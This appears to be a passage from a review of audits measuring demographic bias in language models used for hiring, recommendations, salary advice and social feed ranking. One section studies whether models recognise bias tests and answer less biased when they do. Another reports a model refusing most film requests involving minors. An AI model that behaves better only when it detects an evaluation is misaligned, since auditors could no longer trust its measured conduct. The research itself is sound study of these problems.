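Two years later, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini (*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, 2026). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a Standard American English version that expressed the same intent. The models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Even when rating one tweet at a time, all three models generally gave the standard versions better ratings. For articulation, the gap was moderately large, at about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

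The gaps mostly grew when the models were given both versions together, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the two dialects in the prompt further widened the side-by-side gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the 2024 finding that models describe a group more favourably when the prompt names it. But their labels named a dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, so both results may be right. *Aligning to What?* (2025) challenges the 2024 finding more directly. In every model it tested, the traits most associated with African Americans were unfavourable on average, even when the prompt named the group.

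Models may treat the standard dialect as the default. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models gave a higher probability to a standard continuation even when the preceding text was in African American English. When they had to choose between two continuations, though, Gemma-3 chose the one that matched the text's dialect 63% of the time. Rating tweets and continuing texts are both very different from screening applicants, so these tests don't show whether current models would still suggest less prestigious jobs to people who write in African American English.

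### The wording of the job advertisement

Most audits change the candidate and keep the job the same. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) also changed the job advertisement. The study asked six small open-weight models that can run on consumer hardware to act as a recruitment agent and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate.

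The gender test used 20 advertisements written in agentic language and 20 in communal language. Women scored 6.72 on average with the agentic advertisements and 7.53 with the communal ones. Men scored 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that chance could explain. The descriptions caused most of the difference for women, since the job titles alone had no clear effect.

This is weaker evidence of a penalty against women than it first appears. Women scored only 0.13 points below men with agentic advertisements and 0.42 points above them with communal ones. There was no neutral advertisement for comparison, so communal language may have raised women's scores as much as agentic language lowered them.

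The race test used 20 pairs of job advertisements, with the same job title within each pair. One advertisement welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other used what the researchers call coded-exclusion language, such as asking for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

| Candidate's stated group | Inclusive advertisement | Coded-exclusion advertisement | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
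| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |

Coded-exclusion language lowered scores most for the three non-white groups. But those groups started well ahead of white candidates, and on average they still scored slightly higher after the drop. Mistral was the one exception, scoring non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones when the advertisements used coded-exclusion language.

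Much of the difference between groups came from stating the candidate's race outright. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested this separately by having the model play a job seeker and rate its interest in the job. Coded-exclusion language lowered interest by 0.73 points when no race was stated, 0.68 when the job seeker was white, and 1.60 when the job seeker was Black. Stating that the job seeker was Black therefore accounts for about 0.87 points of the 1.60-point drop, or just over half. The researchers didn't repeat the test with the model as recruiter.

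The recruiter prompt also left out the candidate's qualifications. It included only the gender or race and a note that no other background was available, so the models had little else to respond to. Recommending a job to someone also differs from deciding whether to interview them. An agent might reasonably steer a Black job seeker towards an employer that openly welcomes minority applicants.

With full résumés, the effect may largely disappear. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) tried to provoke bias in three current models by using culture-fit language, weaker candidates and a more casual prompt. Racial and gender bias stayed very small, although the one open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status. But added context can have a larger effect. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks that added realistic hiring details and found gaps of up to 12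 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

### Rating one at a time and ranking side by side

Lukk tested whether question format could explain why audits contradict each other. He gave fourteen models requests for charitable aid that differed in the claimant's name and circumstances. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind white ones, and Black claimants showed no clear gap. So an auditor could report favouritism towards minorities or a penalty against Asian claimants, depending only on the format.

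Vohra and Ravikiran then checked whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each area, they combined each of 12 profiles with 40 names covering four racial groups and both genders. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in groups of four.

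Some groups of four applications differed only in the names, while others also differed in quality so that the prompt looked less like a test. Across the whole set, each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every list position, so the researchers could estimate the effect of race even though it could not be seen in any single group.

The 36 planned comparisons set Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men, in three areas and three formats. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two false alarms in 36 tests. None of the 36 gaps was statistically significant after correcting for this. In hiring, Black applicants were 0.2 percentage points less likely than white ones to make the shortlist, a gap well within chance. The test could have detected a gap of about half a point, far smaller than the 2.1-point gap among human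 employers.

The rating result was less clear. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring, about half the advantage that Lukk found. The difference was positive in four of the five models, but it was statistically significant only before the correction for multiple tests. A slight preference for Black applicants in ratings would fit most earlier audits of chat models.

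Roy and colleagues also found little or no bias from names. They added Indian surnames to their résumés, only some of which were associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups protected by India's constitution. The type of surname had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting. Individual scores could still differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave both "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 for a mid-level technology job, but when the researchers removed two qualifications, it gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78. Of the two surnames, only Nadar is associated with the protected groups. These examples are weak evidence of caste bias because the researchers picked them after seeing the results, and other pairs differed in the opposite direction.

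### Could the test have missed a real gap?

A test can find no gap because there is none or because the test is too weak to detect it. To check whether their test was too weak, Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error on the last estimate included zero. The ranking penalty that Lukk reported was 0.067 places, smaller than all three planted gaps, so this check doesn't show that the test could have detected it.

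Vohra and Ravikiran used an equivalence test, which is better than an ordinary test for showing that any gap is too small to matter. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no gap and looks for evidence against it. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a gap that would matter, called the margin, and check whether the data can rule out a gap that large. Vohra and Ravikiran based their margins on Lukk's results, using 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings.

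The hiring ratings ruled out a gap between Black and white applicants larger than 0.084 points, just inside the margin. The original hiring rankings were too imprecise, ruling out only gaps larger than 0.174 places. The researchers therefore collected another 12,000 ranked applications, which lowered that limit to 0.052 places. They decided to do this after seeing the first results, so the evidence is a little weaker than it would be from a test with a sample size fixed in advance.

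This comparison also involves different groups. The 0.052 limit is for Black applicants, but Lukk found the ranking penalty of 0.067 for Asian claimants and no clear penalty for Black claimants. The hiring result rules out a penalty of that size for Black applicants, but not for Asian applicants. The lending and triage rankings weren't precise enough to rule one out either.

The formats also differed slightly. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and they suggest that forcing models to put requests in strict order may have caused part of the earlier reversal. When two applications are identical, a model that can't declare a tie has to use something irrelevant to separate them. But all these ranking effects are tiny. A penalty of 0.067 places amounts to a candidate dropping one place in about every 15 rankings.

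### The order of the candidates

In the disguised rankings, the first candidate on the list gained 0.11 places on average, or about one place in every nine rankings. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect that Vohra and Ravikiran measured on the same rankings. The estimates are too imprecise to be certain that position matters more than race or gender, but the position effect is large enough to produce a false racial gap if an auditor keeps listing one group first.

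Roy and colleagues found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Given two résumés of different quality, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, both models picked it less than half the time, though they could also declare a tie. With four résumés, the models were most likely to pick the strongest when it came last.

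The two studies used different models, prompts and résumés, so the reason for their disagreement isn't obvious. An employer can't assume that a screening system favours the top or the bottom of a list. If the list is in alphabetical or date order, a position effect could also produce a group difference, because surnames and application times may differ between groups.

### Do models recognise that they are being tested?

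Lukk also asked his models to divide $10,000 among the claimants. When the requests differed only in names that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the claimants' circumstances also differed, it did so only 2% of the time. The average gap between white claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121, which is about 5% of the $2,500 each person would get if four claimants shared the money equally. He suggests that models may detect an obvious bias test and behave better than they otherwise would.

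But the increase may be partly noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favoured, so random differences can't cancel out, and there are more of them when the requests describe different circumstances. He also acknowledges a simpler reason for the equal splits, which is that people with identical needs should get equal amounts.

Vohra and Ravikiran added a control in which they gave the models four applications that were identical except for a hobby or a neighbourhood, with names from a single demographic group. The models ranked these as ties every time, just as they did when the names signalled different races. So a tie may only mean that the applications are otherwise the same. Lukk had argued that equal splits were specific to race and gender, because models didn't split money equally between people who were in need for different reasons. But unlike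 a hobby, the reason someone needs help is a real difference between requests.

The researchers also showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. In one version the model chose from a list that included a test of fairness, and in the other it answered in its own words. The table gives the share of requests that the models called a fairness or bias test.

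| What the model had seen | Choosing from a list | In its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Applications of varying quality, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Applications of varying quality, names from one group | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 10% to 96%, depending on the model | 0% |

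Models nearly always recognise obvious fairness tests. But having them choose from a list of answers overstates how well they detect tests, since they chose "fairness test" for 74% of the mixed-quality requests that contained no racial or gender contrast. When they answered in their own words, they hardly ever identified the disguised tests.

Most of the hiring audits of chat models showed the model one application at a time, and no model's output identified a single application as a bias test unprompted. This makes it less likely that those audits found small gaps only because the models detected a test and gave less biased answers. It isn't proof, since a model's later description of a request may not reflect how it processed that request at the time.

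Identical applications are also unsuitable for testing side-by-side comparisons, because models will declare a tie if they can. Kondapally and colleagues may have found larger gaps in side-by-side comparisons because their paired tweets said the same thing in different words, which gave the models a difference to judge.

### What a sound audit needs

An audit should use the same model, prompt, type of answer and settings as the employer. If the employer ranks applicants in batches, auditing individual ratings isn't enough. Even the reasoning setting can change the result. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on step-by-step reasoning in two models, the rating advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

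The auditor also needs to know whether the model recognizes the intended sign of group membership. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind 504 of their résumé versions. The models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time and the white ones 8%, mostly because they answered that the group couldn't be determined. Comparing the Black and white versions is therefore closer to comparing a Black candidate with one of unknown race. Auditors who use several signs, such as names, dialect and descriptive phrases, should vary them separately as well as together.

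An audit needs to test every group on the same applications, because differences in application quality can otherwise look like bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, one version of the prompt seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 against Black applicants. But the schedule that assigned names to applications had accidentally put Black names on weaker ones. Those applications averaged 2.96 with the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was close to zero.

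An audit needs a control with a known difference, such as a planted gap or a clearly weaker résumé, to show that it can detect one. It also needs a control with no difference, to show how much answers vary anyway. In a small test with GPT-4o-mini, Keita and colleagues measured how far the top five job recommendations overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Male and female versions of a résumé scored 0.527, and two answers to exactly the same prompt scored 0.517. The test therefore provided no evidence that gender changed the recommendations, although 0.527 alone would have looked like substantial disagreement.

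If the model compares candidates, the auditor should put every group in every position equally often and report the effect of position. The auditor should also report how many individual decisions change when the name changes.

Finally, before collecting data, the auditor should decide how large a gap would matter, and then collect enough to rule out a gap of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran borrowed their margins from another experiment, which made sense for checking its results, but an employer should start from the number of people affected. Their hiring test could detect a gap of about half a percentage point in yes-or-no decisions. If 50,000 Black applicants went through such a screen, a gap of that size would mean about 250 fewer of them were shortlisted. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as much data.

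## Do people get different recommendations because of who they seem to be?

Language models have often suggested different films, jobs, universities and salaries depending on the gender, nationality or financial background that users mention. Different film suggestions may be harmless or even suit the user better, but it is hard to defend advising a woman to ask for less pay than a man applying for the same job. Nearly all the evidence comes from models released by spring 2025 and from requests that state the user's group outright, so it is a weaker guide to current models and to cases where a model must infer the user's group.

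### How a model recommends

In the simplest case, a user tells a chatbot which director they like and asks for twenty films, and the model writes a list from what it learned in training. A streaming service can also give the model a record of what the user has watched and how they rated it. In other systems, separate software picks the candidates and the model only ranks them. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, add that some services use a model to turn a user's history into a description of their tastes, or to explain why an item is on the list.

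A request may state the user's gender or age, but Ma and colleagues note that a model can also infer such traits from names, occupations, writing style and earlier conversation. Pronouns can also indicate gender, as when someone asks for jobs that "she" could apply for. A name or turn of phrase that women use more often can make some titles likelier than others, even if the model doesn't first decide that the user is a woman. Slang or a mention of a warehouse night shift can hint at class in the same way.

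Rampisela (2025) explains in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that user-side fairness usually concerns how good the recommendations are. To measure it, researchers have to know what each user would have liked. Many audits of language models instead measure how much the list of recommendations changes when the user's group changes, which is easier.

### The neutral request and the cued request

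In the standard test, researchers send a neutral request, such as one from "a fan" of a certain singer, and then the same request with a group cue, such as "a female fan". They compare the two lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of different items on either. If each list has ten items and six appear on both, the similarity is

6 ÷ (10 + 10 − 6) = 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43.

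Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

Keita and colleagues' small test of job recommendations showed that a score of 0.43 means little until researchers know how much two answers to the neutral request differ. If the answers to two neutral requests overlap by only 0.45, the cue has hardly changed anything, whereas an overlap of 0.90 would mean it has changed a lot. Researchers can nearly eliminate the randomness in a model's answers, but any extra word may still alter the list. A second control, with a cue that shouldn't matter, helps separate the effect of the group from that of the extra word.

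### Films and music

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, built the first benchmark of this kind. They asked ChatGPT to recommend 20 songs or films to fans of each of 500 singers and 500 directors, with the randomness turned down. They then added cues for eight traits to the requests and averaged how similar each group's lists were to the neutral lists, which came from requests without those cues. For five of the traits, the table shows the groups whose lists were most and least similar to the neutral ones.

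| Cue | Songs, closest | Songs, furthest | Films, closest | Films, furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Country | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Body size | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

With 20 films, a score of 0.49 means that the lists share about 13 titles, and 0.33 means about 10. Body size is a rough control because it has no obvious bearing on taste in films. Adding it still replaced about six of the 20 films, so much of the change in the other rows may come from adding any word at all. That doesn't explain why some racial terms changed the list more than others, but one of the four terms was "yellow", which few users would call themselves, and the odd phrasing might itself have affected the results.

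Zhang and colleagues focused mainly on people who don't mention their group. They argue that if the neutral list resembles the list for American fans more than the one for African fans, the model is treating Americans as the default. In their results, the list for African fans was further from the neutral list, in both English and Chinese. But this makes African fans worse off only if the list for "an African fan" is closer to what they want than the neutral one. If that list is a stereotype, they may be better off with the neutral one.

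The measure can also miss obvious stereotyping. Suppose a model recommends action films to men and romances to women, and each list shares ten titles with the neutral list. Both groups get the same score, so the measured gap is zero.

Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024), in *CFaiRLLM*, argue that a changed list may be good personalisation. They compare each list with films the user is known to have liked, and check whether the cue makes the list less accurate. One of their example users enjoyed comedies and action films from 1977 to 1998. When the prompt says that the user is female, most of the titles change, but the new list matches her known tastes as well as the neutral one does. This would be unfair by Zhang and colleagues' test but not by Deldjoo and Di Noia's. When the prompt says that she is a female teenager, the list stays close to the neutral one but loses both of the films that matched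 her tastes, so it would be fair by Zhang and colleagues' test and unfair by Deldjoo and Di Noia's.

Using film ratings and music-listening records, Deldjoo and Di Noia found that combining traits such as age and gender widened the gaps, especially for music. Their measure is closer to what users care about, but it depends on past choices. It counts a recommended film as a miss if the user never saw it, even if they would have loved it. If an earlier recommender showed women mostly romances, their histories will make romances look like accurate recommendations.

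In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, though all are now at least a year and a half old. They gave each model films from a user's history and compared the lists it recommended with and without cues for gender, ethnicity and age. When the prompt used the most recent films in the history, the average similarity between lists was 0.50 for GPT-4.1, 0.48 for Claude 4 and 0.23 for o4-mini, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. On lists of ten films, that would be about seven shared titles for GPT-4.1 and fewer than four for o4-mini.

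o4-mini's low score doesn't show that it treats groups differently. Mekky and colleagues describe the model as particularly sensitive to cues about minors, but its score for minors was 0.224, only slightly below its average of 0.231. A model whose lists change by about the same amount for every group may just be unstable, and repeating the neutral request would test for this.

Refusals can also look like bias. Llama-3.2-3B refused more than 2,200 requests, 99.4% of them involving minors. Because an empty answer shares nothing with the neutral list, the model's similarity score for minors was 0.001. Mekky and colleagues attribute this to safety filtering rather than demographic bias, and they warn that refusals make such scores misleading. Refusals can't explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's low scores, though Mekky and colleagues say they do. That model refused only 31 requests, and its similarity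 score averaged 0.094, the same for minors as for everyone else.

An audit should count both refusals and changed lists, but separately. A teenager who asks for a film recommendation and gets no answer has received worse service because of their age, whatever the reason for the filter.

In *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, Sah, Lian and colleagues (2026) ran Zhang and colleagues' test on Gemini 1.5 Flash. However, 32 of their figures for film recommendations match, to four decimal places, the 2023 figures for ChatGPT's song recommendations. This is presumably a copying error, and it makes the results unusable until someone corrects them.

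### University advice by class and gender

*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, September 2025) tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, for bias in university recommendations. The researchers wrote 360 profiles of final-year students, combining 40 nationalities, three genders and three financial backgrounds. Each student asked for three universities with master's programmes where they had a good chance of getting in, and the researchers sent each request to each model ten times.

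A university's reputation score runs from 1 for the top of the QS world ranking to 0 for universities that are unranked or placed 1,200th or lower. The table gives the average score for each stated background.

| Model | High-class | Moderate-class | Low-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

All three models suggested less prestigious universities to poorer students, with prestige scores dropping 41% for Mistral and 12% for Llama. Mistral's scores correspond to a ranking of about 44th for rich students and 513th for poor ones. Some of that difference may come from unranked universities, which count as zero.

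A poorer student might reasonably prefer somewhere closer and cheaper, and Shailya and colleagues do report higher accessibility scores for poorer students. Those scores are based on distance, with a formula that penalises distance more for the poor:

accessibility = e^(−λ × distance in km),

where λ is 0.0001 for high-class students and 0.001 for low-class ones. But Mistral's average score for high-class students was 0.15, which would put the typical recommended university about 19,000 km away, almost on the other side of the planet. Something must be wrong with either the scores or the published formula, so they can't show whether poorer students got anything in return for the lower prestige.

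Gender affected which subjects the models recommended more than how prestigious the universities were. Mistral suggested slightly more prestigious universities to women than to men, and the other two models showed almost no difference. But all three matched programmes to students' interests better for men. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's average match between programmes and interests was 0.79 for men, 0.69 for women and 0.63 for transgender students. Even when the request mentioned a strong record in engineering, women and transgender students got many suggestions in social policy.

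These are small models, and larger ones may give better advice. Also, few students would describe themselves as having a "low-class financial background". In hiring tests, models responded much more to a stated group than to a name that suggested it, and the same may be true here.

### Job suggestions by nationality and gender

Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, used more natural cues. They asked ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA for jobs and typical salaries for a friend who had just been laid off. Each prompt called the friend "he" or "she" and named one of 19 countries the friend might have to return to if they found no work. They used three wordings and collected 50 answers for each combination of wording, country and pronoun.

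ChatGPT suggested very different jobs to Mexicans than to people of other nationalities. In two of the three prompt wordings, it suggested software and engineering jobs in over 90% of answers for every other nationality. For Mexicans, the share was below 15% in all three. The median salary of the jobs it suggested was $30,000 for Mexican men and $29,000 for Mexican women, compared with $85,000 to $106,000 for the other 18 countries. LLaMA also suggested the lowest-paid jobs to Mexicans, but the difference was smaller.

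The gender differences were mostly in the type of job. In two of the three wordings, ChatGPT suggested driving, warehouse and labouring work more often to men than to women, by over 20 percentage points, while both models suggested assistant and administrative roles more often to women. Yet the median salaries ChatGPT suggested for men and women from the same country were usually close, so an audit of pay alone would have missed the stereotyping.

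Comparing each nationality only with a neutral request would have wrongly made the answers for the Mexican friend look normal and everyone else's look like the exception. When the request mentioned no country, the median salary was $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women, which was closest to the results for the Mexican friend. The neutral request also left out having to leave the United States, which probably changed how ChatGPT understood the problem. Salinas and colleagues could see the bias against Mexicans because they also compared the nationalities with each other, using requests that differed in a single word.

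This study tested GPT-3.5, a version of ChatGPT that is more than three years old, so its finding about Mexico may not apply to current models.

### Salary advice

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested what salary language models tell users to request at the start of a negotiation. The users were applying for junior or senior specialist jobs in Denver, in five fields such as law and engineering. They either gave one fact about themselves, such as being female, Hispanic or a refugee, or gave none. The researchers sent each request 30 times to Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B to compare the gaps between groups with the ordinary variation between answers.

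One study compared the salaries that language models suggested to men and women, to each pair of four ethnic groups, and to each pair of three kinds of migrant. Of the 400 comparisons, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. GPT-4o mini had the fewest, 21 out of 100, and Mixtral had the most, 34. When suggestions differed between groups, the models tended to suggest lower salaries to women, people of colour, Hispanic people and refugees, and higher ones to expatriates.

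The researchers then combined the traits that had received the highest and lowest average advice. The models suggested significantly more to a "male Asian expatriate" than to a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. This contrast is extreme by design and isn't typical of two ordinary users.

These counts, like the shares of tests in which Wilson and Caliskan found bias, don't show how large the gaps are or how much money they would cost anyone.

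The same models showed almost no bias on a more familiar test, multiple-choice exam questions. When Sorokovikova and colleagues told them to answer as a man, a woman, a migrant and so on, only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant, fewer than expected by chance. But when a user gave an answer and asked whether it was correct, some models answered yes more often to women than to men, including when the answer was wrong. A developer who checked only exam scores would have missed both this and the difference in salary advice.

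Few people would mention being a Hispanic refugee when asking about pay. Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that they may not need to, because ChatGPT can now use information from earlier conversations. This concern is plausible, but they put the cue in the request itself, so their experiment doesn't show whether a remembered or guessed trait has the same effect.

The salary results resemble those from employer-side tests, where several models estimated lower pay for women than for men with the same résumé. If a woman asks for less on a chatbot's advice, and the employer's model also estimates lower pay for her, nothing in the negotiation corrects either figure.

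### When should a cue change the answer?

Salinas and colleagues argue that every group should get roughly the same distribution of job suggestions, because a person's gender or nationality is not evidence of their skills. Deldjoo and Di Noia would allow the suggestions to differ as long as they are equally useful to each group. Which rule makes sense depends on whether the cue about a person's identity is relevant to the request.

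A user's age can be a good reason to change a recommendation. If a 12-year-old asks for a film, a model should suggest films suitable for children rather than refuse to answer or give the same list it would give an adult.

Gender is irrelevant when a user asks what salary to request for a senior engineering job in Denver, because the work, the city and the applicant's experience are the same either way. Women earn less on average, but that doesn't make a lower figure better advice for them. The user asked for an opening bid, and employers rarely offer more than an applicant asks for, so a model that suggests less to women helps to maintain the existing pay gap.

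The university requests fall somewhere in between. A student who mentions having little money probably wants the model to take fees into account, and may be glad to hear about a cheaper university nearby. That is a reason to add information about costs and scholarships, but not to leave out the best universities, because the student may qualify for funding there and can't choose a university the model never mentions.

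It also matters how the model got the cue. Deldjoo and Di Noia note that some users mention their identity because they want tailored suggestions. A user whose gender the model has guessed from their writing style hasn't asked for tailoring, and may never find out that the guess affected the answer. A guess is also least useful when the model already has a good record of the user's tastes. Deldjoo and Di Noia describe a fan of action films who gets "Eat Pray Love" after mentioning that she is a middle-aged woman, even though the model already had her viewing history, which was a better guide to what she wanted.

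## Whose posts do language-model rankers show?

Language models that rank social media posts tend to pick posts about news and social issues, which gives more visibility to the people who write about those subjects most. In the most careful test so far, authors aged 65 and over gained visibility and Black authors lost it, even when the models were given only the text of each post. The test used general chat models instead of the rankers that X and LinkedIn run, so it shows how unequal visibility can arise but doesn't measure the inequality on a real feed.

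### Where language models now rank feeds

In October 2025, Elon Musk announced that X would move its ranking to Grok, the language model from his company xAI. According to Social Media Today, he expected the change to help new users and small accounts, "where you post something great, but nobody sees it".

X's ranker works quite differently from a chatbot that reads posts and picks the best ones. In the documentation for its feed code, X (2026) describes a model with Grok's architecture that takes a record of what a user has liked, replied to and shared, and predicts how they would react to each new post. It estimates the probability of 15 actions, and the feed software combines them:

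score = sum of (weight of each action × its predicted probability).

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while mutes, blocks and reports have negative ones. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick puts the current weights at 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". He is an X user who reviews each release of the code with an AI model's help, so these figures are unofficial. If he is right, a one-percentage-point rise in the predicted chance of "not interested" cancels a rise of about 79 points in the predicted chance of a like.

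Readers' prejudices can enter the ranking through these predictions. If some readers tend to mute or dismiss posts in African American English, for example, the model could learn to predict this and keep such posts away from similar readers. X's documentation gives no results by author group, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

X also has a separate service, Grox, that sorts posts into categories and checks them for spam and rule-breaking. What the ranker optimizes for may change. In October 2026, Musk said X was developing models that better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

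LinkedIn uses language models more directly. In March 2026 it published a technical account of its rebuilt feed, which PPC Land (2026) calls its most detailed disclosure about how it ranks content. One language model now finds posts that may suit a member, much as an embedding model matches résumés to jobs. LinkedIn gives this model a text description of each post and each member. The post's description includes author information, engagement counts and the post itself, and the member's includes their profile, skills, work history and the posts they have engaged with (ByteByteGo's *How LinkedIn Feed Uses LLMs to Serve 1.3 Billion Users*). A second model then ranks the posts using more than a thousand of the member's past interactions. VentureBeat quotes LinkedIn as saying that the ranking never relies on demographic attributes.

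Bluesky users can build their own feeds with Attie, an app that runs on Anthropic's Claude. Attie is separate from the main Bluesky app and was invite-only when it launched in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). The user describes the posts they want, and a coding agent builds the feed (Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant*). Claude's preferences could therefore affect the rules it writes, even if it doesn't rank every post itself.

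### A test with verified authors

To measure creator-side fairness, researchers need to know the social group of each post's author. Most have guessed it from the author's posts or profile, which is risky because the wording that leads them to label an author as young or Black may itself affect the post's ranking.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*. They used 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 members of a YouGov survey panel, who had stated their own gender, age, race, ideology, party, education, income, marital status and religiosity. They sorted the posts by date into 100 batches of 100 and asked each model to pick the top ten from every batch.

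The researchers tested GPT-4o Mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. The first dates from 2024 and the other two from 2025, so all are more than a year old. They did not test Grok.

Each model worked under six instructions. One just said "Rank these posts", and the others asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, generate engagement, inform people or provoke debate. The researchers also varied the information that came with each post:

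- the text alone
- the text and data about the author's account, such as follower numbers
- the text and data about the post, such as likes and retweets
- the text and both kinds of platform data
- all of the above and the author's nine survey answers

This makes 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 combinations, all using the same batches. Pagan and colleagues compared them to separate three ways a group might gain or lose visibility. A model may prefer the kind of posts the group writes, rely on likes and follower counts that already differ between groups, or respond to an author's group itself when given that information.

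### What the models preferred

When the models were given only the posts' text and the instruction "Rank these posts", the share of posts about news and social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they picked than among the rest. Across the six instructions, the picked posts were 14 to 40 characters longer on average and usually more negative and more opinionated. The models tended not to pick posts that mentioned another user, which are often part of a conversation.

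These preferences changed whose posts appeared. Authors aged 65 and over wrote a larger share of the chosen posts than of the others, by 3.5 percentage points, while the share for authors aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower. The share was 3.8 points higher for left-leaning authors and 2.6 points higher for right-leaning authors, but 4.9 points lower for centrists. Claude and Gemini favoured men, while GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured women.

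Black authors lost between 1.6 and 2.7 points, depending on the model, a sizable loss for a group that made up only 8.6% of the sample. If they also wrote 8.6% of the posts, the models picked between 7.2% and 8.3% of their posts, compared with just over 10% of everyone else's. The ratio of the first rate to the second ranges from 0.70 to 0.82. The four-fifths rule doesn't apply to feeds, but in hiring, ratios like these would be close to or below the rule's 0.80 threshold.

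This estimate is based on about 86 Black authors. All three models ranked the same posts, so their agreement doesn't provide three independent findings about Black authors in general. A different 86 people might have written more posts that the models rank highly.

The instruction strongly affected the gaps between groups. When Pagan and colleagues asked for posts that would provoke debate, the average gap across all groups was 3.1 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 when they asked for posts that would go viral, generate engagement or interest a general audience. The debate instruction gave men an advantage of 11.5 points, while the viral one produced almost no gender gap. Even GPT-4o Mini, which favoured women by about 7 points when asked for posts that would generate engagement, favoured men by about the same amount when asked for posts that would provoke debate. A product manager could therefore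 change which authors benefit by editing one line of a prompt, probably without meaning to.

### How a preference for news becomes an age gap

In the YouGov sample, 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 were about news and social concerns, compared with 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 and over. Suppose each group writes 1,000 posts, and a ranker picks only from the news posts, without favouring either group's. It has 153 posts from the younger group and 487 from the older one, so the older group's share of places is

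487 ÷ (487 + 153) = 487 ÷ 640 = 76%.

The ranker never sees anyone's age, but topic acts as a proxy for it.

No model in the test was that strict. News posts made up 34.7% of the whole sample, so a 27.6-point difference means that the models picked about 17.2% of news posts and 6.2% of the others. If a ranker applied those rates to the same 2,000 posts, it would pick

(0.487 × 17.2%) + (0.513 × 6.2%) = 11.6%

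of the older group's posts and

(0.153 × 17.2%) + (0.847 × 6.2%) = 7.9%

of the younger group's. The older authors would then get about 59% of the places. This is still a large advantage for two groups that wrote equally often, and it comes from topic alone. The 15.3% figure is shaky, though, because only 16 of the 1,000 authors were under 25.

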